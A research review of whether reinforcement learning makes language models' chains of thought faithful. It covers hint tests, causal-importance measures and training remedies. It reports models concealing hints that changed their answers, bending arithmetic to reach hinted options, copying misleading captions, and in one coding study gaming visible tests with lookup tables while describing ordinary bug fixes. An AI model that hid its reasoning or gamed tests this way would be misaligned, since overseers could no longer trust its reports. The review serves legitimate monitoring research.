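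*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) splits faithfulness into three conditions. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer.

- Sufficiency: the chain of thought leaves little doubt about the answer, so the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
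- Necessity: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

The derivation written after reading the answer key meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the model would still answer 117 if someone deleted it.

Researchers can't check faithfulness directly because, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) acknowledges, they have no separate view of a model's real internal reasoning to compare with the chain of thought. Instead, they examine what the chain of thought leaves out, or alter it and see whether the answer changes.

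### What a reward for the answer favours

GRPO reinforces all the steps in a successful rollout equally, even those that had no effect on the answer. Suppose that training prompts contain a useful hint, and that the model initially relies on it in half of its rollouts and mentions it in a fifth of those. Relying on the hint earns more reward, so training pushes the share of rollouts that rely on it towards 100%. Mentioning the hint changes neither the answer nor the reward. If the model still mentions the hint in only a fifth of the rollouts that rely on it, the share of all rollouts that use the hint without mentioning it rises from 40% towards 80%.

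The mention rate could also fall, because reasoning without a mention is more common here and training tends to reinforce whichever successful path the model already samples more often.

One reason to think that a model's written reasoning does explain its answers is that the model cannot solve some problems without it. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before choosing the next token. On a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If the written steps don't help it compute the answer, the rollout usually fails, so the reward favours steps that do.

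Some evidence supports this argument. In a case study on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot describes an earlier replication in which eleven models readily followed simple hints but wrote out their calculations when they needed them to use a hint.

The argument applies only to the steps that a model needs to write down. The rest of the chain of thought may be inaccurate, and the model may not mention why it chose one approach over another. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) find in the OpenAI report *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some changes to model architecture improve models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought. Later models may therefore need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems.

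### The hint test

In the hint test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the chain of thought mentions it.

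The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards made the reasoning more faithful at first, but Pan and colleagues note that the improvement levelled off before faithfulness was high. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This fits the calculation above, in which the model uses the hint more but does not become more likely to mention it.

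Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size.

These higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1's own score also rose, from 39% in the earlier test to 74.8% in this one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B.

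The grading method also matters a great deal. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a second method that searched for key phrases and then sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
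| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods differ on the professor hint because the phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only mentions that the reasoning depended on. The choice of method even changes the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other. Both methods may also slightly underestimate faithfulness, because some switches to the hinted answer would have happened by chance, leaving no influence to report.

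A user who sees only the final response learns much less than someone who reads the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final response in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was mentioned in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the final responses.

### Which stage of training changes faithfulness?

Most of these models had been through several kinds of training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Dhoot tested OLMo-3 after each training stage, on 100 questions with 20 rollouts each. The prompt's metadata listed a wrong answer.

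The pretrained model gave the answer suggested by a misleading hint in about one rollout in ten. Supervised training nearly doubled that rate, but the model concealed the hint's influence in only 43% of those cases, the lowest figure of any stage. Preference training raised concealment to over 50%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced use of the hint to its lowest level but did not meaningfully change how often the model concealed its influence.

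After preference training, the model often altered constants, signs or arithmetic until its derivation reached the hinted option. Such a chain of thought can lead step by step to the answer but omit the reason the model chose those steps. A test of only the link between the reasoning and the answer would miss this omission.

Results for other models are mixed. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B that differed mainly in their later training, and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found an early improvement followed by a plateau or slight decline in most of its tests, much like Chen and Benton's result.

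In one study, researchers used GRPO for 800 steps to train two small models that could already reason at length. A second model then read each chain of thought and tried to detect whether something such as a hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the share of influenced cases that this second model detected multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly cleared. If it detects 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72.

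Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but the score then fell 0.04 below that peak. Training on a mixture of subjects raised it by 0.15 early on and by another 0.09 later. The comparison favours early training, because it measures the early gain up to the best early checkpoint and the later gain from there. Even so, the score kept improving with the mixture but not with mathematics alone, so a plateau isn't inevitable.

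The improvement may not mean that answers depend more on the reasoning. Scores tended to be higher when the model's entropy was lower and when both the reasoning and the answer put more attention weight on the prompt. They tended to be lower when the answer put more attention weight on the reasoning. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a model can become easier to monitor by writing more predictable text that stays close to the prompt.

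Xiong and colleagues also found lower scores on harder test problems, which they attribute to models falling back on the hint when they can't work out the answer. This is consistent with the argument from necessary steps, because harder problems should need more writing only if the prompt offers no easier way to reach the answer.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the link between reasoning and answer directly. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain of thought short at each token and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole chain. Then

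$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli means the formula treats the answer as a yes-or-no event with the given probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 at the end of the reasoning chain. If the probability was 0.9 before the reasoning began and stayed there, CIR is 0. If it was 0.1 for the first 70% of the chain and then jumped to 0.9, each cut in that first 70% contributes 0.53, and CIR is 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 0.37.

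The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), asks whether an outside reader can follow the chain of thought without seeing the question. It first deletes every exact copy of the answer from the chain. A verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads what is left and predicts the answer twice, once with the question ($a_{\text{with}}$) and once without it ($a_{\text{without}}$). The chain passes if the two predictions match:

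$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & a_{\text{with}} = a_{\text{without}} \\ 0 & a_{\text{with}} \neq a_{\text{without}} \end{cases}$$

In the ordered-pairs problem, deleting "117" would still leave the verifier with 51 + 67 − 1, which is enough to compute the answer. Despite its name, SR is closer to what Jia and colleagues call completeness, because it tests whether the question adds anything to the chain. It is also lenient, because a chain can pass with steps missing.

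The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model that had not gone through RLVR. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. For each task, the researchers trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples and limited its reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. On a task about transforming matrices, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B's reasoning had shrunk even further by the end of training, to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

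The main exception was tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. CIR and SR both reliably improved on those tasks. SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose less.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the model needed the reasoning by repeating the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was 5.3 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. These results are good evidence that training can leave unused reasoning in place when a model doesn't need it, and that it tends to produce reasoning the model uses when that reasoning helps.

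The results depend on the task and the model. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Both measures rose with an accuracy gain of 45 points, so a gain of 50 points is not a sharp threshold. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. A model also learns a direct route to the answer more easily from thousands of examples of one narrow task than from varied problems.

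### What cutting the reasoning short can miss

CIR depends on when the model reaches its answer as well as on whether it needs the reasoning. Suppose a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its chain of thought and spends the rest checking it. With the same probabilities as before, CIR is only 0.1 × 0.53 ≈ 0.05, even though the model couldn't have answered without that first tenth. If the chain contains the decisive calculation twice, cutting off the second copy changes nothing.

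This is a serious problem for models such as R1, which check their work at length. It probably matters less for the low scores in Yu and colleagues' experiments, because many of those reasoning chains were short or vague, and the model did about as well when trained without them.

A model can also compute the answer before it starts writing and still explain it accurately. If asked for 15% of 80, it might add 10% and 5% internally, then write 8 + 4 = 12. Cutting the chain short would not change the answer, so CIR would be 0, but the text would describe the real calculation. Written reasoning can therefore be accurate even when a low CIR shows that the answer didn't depend on it.

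A high score doesn't show that the model's written reasoning is true either. Pan and colleagues discuss evidence that models trained on R1's reasoning rely heavily on what they write, yet often don't acknowledge what changed their answers. Forcing a model to answer in the middle of a sentence may also lower the answer's probability simply because the model has never had to answer there.

Other tests that alter the reasoning have similar difficulties. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But hiding the chain of thought changed Qwen's answers less, so a measure based on removal ranked the models in the opposite order. A measure of how much small changes in the reasoning affected the answer ranked them in the same order as the hint test. This is weak evidence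 for the second measure, because the comparison covers only two models and uses a hint test as the standard.

Inserting a mistake into the reasoning, like removing text from it, doesn't show whether the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that reasoning models mostly recover from inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have used it and detected the mistake.

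### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to make the reasoning matter more. The first was a short period of imitation before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and used OpenAI's o3-mini to write step-by-step solutions. They then trained the model on the reasoning in those solutions but not the final answers. The table shows approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

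| Solutions imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without imitation and reached about 50–63% with the larger imitation sets. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out each intermediate matrix. The starting point seems to matter a great deal. Among the 40 tasks, too, those that started with higher CIR or SR tended to end with higher scores.

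The second remedy needs no solutions from another model. It adds one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

With a weight of 1, both versions raised CIR and SR and kept accuracy at about the level of ordinary RLVR. They did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve at the start.

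A model can raise its score on a measure it is trained on without becoming more faithful. In the example above, moving the decisive calculation from the first tenth of the chain to the last would raise CIR from 0.05 to about 0.48, even though the answer would depend on the same calculation. A model could also raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. Training on either measure also generally raised the other, which is reassuring.

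But neither measure shows whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced it. A model that adjusts its arithmetic to reach a hinted answer could score well on both, because the answer follows from the written steps and an outside reader can reproduce it.

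## Can a model be trained to explore and still explain itself faithfully?

Besides Yu and colleagues' two remedies, researchers have tried other ways to make written reasoning more faithful. Some reward individual reasoning steps, some change how the reward alters the model's parameters, and some reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model will do. These methods improve different qualities, and some would fail to detect a model that copies 117 from a leaked answer key and then writes a correct derivation.

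### Rewarding single steps

Two 2026 papers use the name FaithRL for different methods. Both methods train on questions that come with documents, so that a checking model can compare each reasoning step with the documents.

*FaithRL* uses questions that require facts from several documents. The dataset lists the facts needed for each question, and a step counts as faithful if it uses only those facts. The method multiplies the advantage of every token in a step by

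$$M = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha & \text{if the advantage is positive} \\ (1-\alpha)(1-v) + \alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is 1 for a faithful step and 0 for an unfaithful one. The best setting was $\alpha = 0$. A successful rollout then reinforces only its faithful steps, and a failed rollout makes only its unfaithful steps less likely. In the rollout that ended at 118, a rule like this would spare the correct factoring.

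The method also rewards the model for declining questions that the documents can't answer. A correct response receives a reward equal to the share of questions the model originally got wrong, a wrong answer is penalized by the share it originally got right, and a needless refusal receives zero reward. Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% right and 32.8% wrong on the training benchmark. At those rates, answering an answerable question has a positive expected reward only if the model has at least a 62% chance of being right.

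During training, the share of faithful steps in Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO didn't meaningfully change it. The gain was only 6.5 points on mathematics problems outside the training data. The table shows the same model's average results on three benchmarks. The remaining responses were needless refusals.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
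| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with step weights | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| Both changes | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The step weights alone lowered accuracy by five points. With both changes, the model gave half as many wrong answers as it did with GRPO, and almost as many right ones. Training took about 14% more GPU time, but the bigger requirement is a dataset that lists the evidence for every question.

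*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets a looser condition, requiring only that the supplied passage support each sentence. If a checking model finds an unsupported sentence, the method cuts the rollout at that point, has the model write a new ending, and trains on both versions. When the answer is right, each supported sentence earns +1 and each unsupported one −1, before penalties for repetition. When the answer is wrong, every token gets −1.

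The condition was loose enough that the model learned to satisfy it with sentences that were true but added nothing, so the researchers penalized sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share of unsupported sentences in responses with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A model not used in training judged the sentences, which makes the result more convincing. Ordinary GRPO made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers better supported but its reasoning less so. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training with only a task reward lowered that model's step-level faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6, while adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

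Unsupported steps can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That figure overstates the usual risk, because the researchers kept only the hardest of five questions in each case.

Both methods improve agreement with a supplied text, but neither is designed to detect whether the model wrote its derivation after reading the answer key.

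### A reward for consistency that taught copying

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call a response faithful if its reasoning reaches the same conclusion as its final answer. They acknowledge that this is a weaker condition than requiring the reasoning to reflect the model's internal computation.

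They first tested five openly released models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. In some tests they put a false caption before the question, and in others they started the model's reasoning with a false statement. Accuracy fell substantially in both cases. When a model recovered from a false start and answered correctly, its reasoning often still supported the wrong answer. The models that resisted false starts best were also the least consistent, even on unaltered questions. Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more accurate under these conditions and more consistent.

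The open models' answers also seemed to depend little on the written reasoning. When the researchers made the models skip it, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by five or six points in the other two.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on up to about 49,000 questions about spatial relations, counting and geometry. The reward depended on the final answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. During training, accuracy rose and entropy fell, but agreement between the reasoning and the answer generally declined, even on ordinary questions. In another run, 40% of the spatial and counting prompts came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning, half of them true and half false. The model became much better at resisting false captions, but agreement between its reasoning and its answers still declined.

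Next, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a correct answer only if a judge model rated the reasoning as consistent with it. Without the added captions and openings, this reward kept reasoning and answers aligned. On ordinary questions, it generally raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. But the model also relied more on misleading text.

Combining this reward with the added captions and openings made training unstable, and the model's output often collapsed. In one example, a false caption described carrot sticks in a photograph as celery. The model trained with captions but without the consistency reward described the orange sticks and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both gave only the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks".

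Zhao and colleagues suspect that the new reward gave the model too much incentive to copy captions. Suppose half of all captions are true, and a model that studies the image answers correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that its reasoning agrees with the answer in 60% of those correct cases. If only the answer counts, studying the image yields an average reward of 0.70 and copying the caption yields 0.50. If the reasoning must agree as well, studying the image yields only 0.42, while copying still yields 0.50 because a copied caption always agrees with an answer taken from it.

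The size of the decline is uncertain because the study gives most of its training results as curves, and random seeds sometimes made more difference than the choice of training data. But the copying shows that a reward based on the text of the reasoning can improve the text without improving the process behind it. The empty sentences in Nie and colleagues' experiment are another example. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor made its reasoning harder to monitor.

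*Drop the Act* (2026) instead bases its training signal on the model's internal activity. A probe (a small classifier) estimates whether the model has already settled on its answer, and training uses this estimate to filter the rewards. This is meant to reduce "theater", the reasoning that a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. Theater fell by 11% to 100% across four domains. However, some of this later reasoning may be a useful check, and removing the rest does not show that the reasoning left in place is complete.

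### Changing the update instead of the reward

A language model can use all the earlier text when it writes its answer, so information from the prompt can reach the answer either directly or through the reasoning. Jia and colleagues keep the usual rollouts, rewards and advantages, but change which of these routes training can strengthen. They tested four methods:

- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens while training calculates the update.
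- The gradient mask leaves the prompt visible to the answer tokens but stops training from strengthening that connection directly.
- CoT Gradient lets the parameters change only through the computation at reasoning tokens.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

CoT Gradient, the most consistent of the four, replaces the usual calculation in each linear layer with

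$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + (X \odot (1-m))\,\operatorname{sg}(W) + b$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $W$ and $b$ are its parameters, and $m$ is 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere. The term $\operatorname{sg}(W)$ has the same value as $W$, so the layer's output is unchanged, but training treats it as a constant. A reward for the answer can therefore alter the weights only through the layer's computation at reasoning tokens.

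The first test used arithmetic problems with a hint from a "Stanford professor" that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a one-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong hints, but its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made that number appear more often. This measure is lenient because a model that works out the right answer on its own will also write the hinted number whenever the hint is correct.

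Jia and colleagues found stronger evidence with a second measurement, in which they changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning had about as much effect as the prompt, or more. CoT Gradient also gave the most accurate answers when the hint was wrong.

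In the second test, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on tests the models could see, so they could cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The lookup table almost never appeared in its reasoning after ordinary training, but usually did with CoT Gradient. The gradient mask gave no such improvement.

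None of the methods stopped the cheating. In the paper's printed examples, the model describes ordinary bugs in its reasoning, then writes out the lookup table as the "corrected version". A reader can spot the cheating, but the explanation around it is still misleading.

In the third test, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to new problems to see whether the effect carried over. The model followed these hints about as often with CoT Gradient as with ordinary training. When it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time with CoT Gradient, while this rate fell during ordinary training. Accuracy without hints was the same for both methods. The two masks required too much compute to run at this size.

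Because the reward is unchanged, a model earns no extra reward for text that merely looks honest. This should reduce the risk of the copying seen in the vision-language study, though no one has compared the two approaches directly.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed question. Unlike the step checks, this test could show that the model copied the answer key. Suppose the model answers 117 with the key and 118 without it. A simulator that sees only the derivation would probably predict 117 in both cases, so the derivation would fail the test.

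In the main experiments, the researchers added a cue to each question, such as the user's own opinion. The model answered with and without the cue, and the simulator tried to predict the answer without the cue from the response with it. If the reasoning led the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten tries. Training then made the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely. Like STaR's rationalization step, this uses reasoning written after the outcome is known, but the rewrite must explain what changed the answer.

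With gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, the main score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The score is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects an influence that is present and how often it correctly finds none. On a set of logic questions, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for someone to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed on the grounds that the act was only slightly rude. After training, it first argued in its reasoning that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still gave the answer the user wanted. The method aims to make the user's influence visible rather than remove it.

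Rewriting also worked better than relying on the model to discover faithful reasoning by sampling. Rewriting raised the score to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On kinds of cue absent from training, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, whereas the average after rewriting was 133.

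The skill was fairly narrow. In Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. For more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different mineral, prediction improved by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that small gain came from changes in the answers, not from better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with general changes, or vice versa. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, though Hase and Potts think rewarding correct answers could prevent this.

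### Does wider exploration make reasoning less faithful?

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) directly measures how training a model to explore affects its faithfulness. In each round, an explorer model trains with a bonus for novelty, and a student then learns from the explorer's shortest correct responses. The bonus typically made the explorer's reasoning less faithful, though the effect was mild by the final round. The student avoided this loss. It also kept a growing share of the explorer's variety in meaning, almost all of it by the fourth round, but not the variety in wording.

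This suggests that one model can explore while another provides the explanations that people read. But it is a single study with one definition of faithfulness. Choosing the shortest correct responses may also have helped by removing steps that the explorer didn't use, so the improvement may not come from separating the two roles.

Other evidence is indirect and mixed. Xiong and colleagues found that lower entropy went with easier monitoring. On medical questions, entropy and the monitorability score had a strong correlation of about −0.82 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The same model's monitorability score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, which they attribute to the model rarely succeeding on hard problems. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, entropy and consistency fell together, so lower entropy doesn't guarantee better explanations.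 The two studies also measure different kinds of faithfulness.

Novelty bonuses could plausibly raise or lower faithfulness, though this is an inference, not a measured result. They could lower it because a model can earn them by describing the same calculation in a new way. The written reasoning would then vary more while revealing less about how the model reached its answer. A bonus could also lead the model to new shortcuts that it doesn't mention.

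Wider exploration could raise faithfulness by giving training more honest reasoning to reinforce. If 2% of rollouts contain an acknowledgment that the model used a hint, a group of eight has only a 15% chance of including at least one such rollout. At 10%, the chance is 57%. Sampling more of these rollouts helps only if the reward favours the acknowledgment.

Sampling more responses also has limits. Hase and Potts report that, for general changes to a question, typically about 75% of single responses are faithful, and about 85% of questions get at least one faithful response when eight are sampled. If every response had the same independent 75% chance of being faithful, nearly all questions would get at least one. Unfaithful reasoning therefore seems to be concentrated on certain questions, where repeated sampling rarely helps and rewriting may be needed.

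Exploration may help more when it starts from the point where the reasoning went wrong. When Nie and colleagues removed the step that writes a new ending after an unsupported sentence, the share of answers supported by the passage fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, close to the untrained model's 66.2%. Removing any other single part of their method caused a smaller loss. These figures measure whether the answer agrees with the passage, not whether the reasoning reveals what produced the answer.
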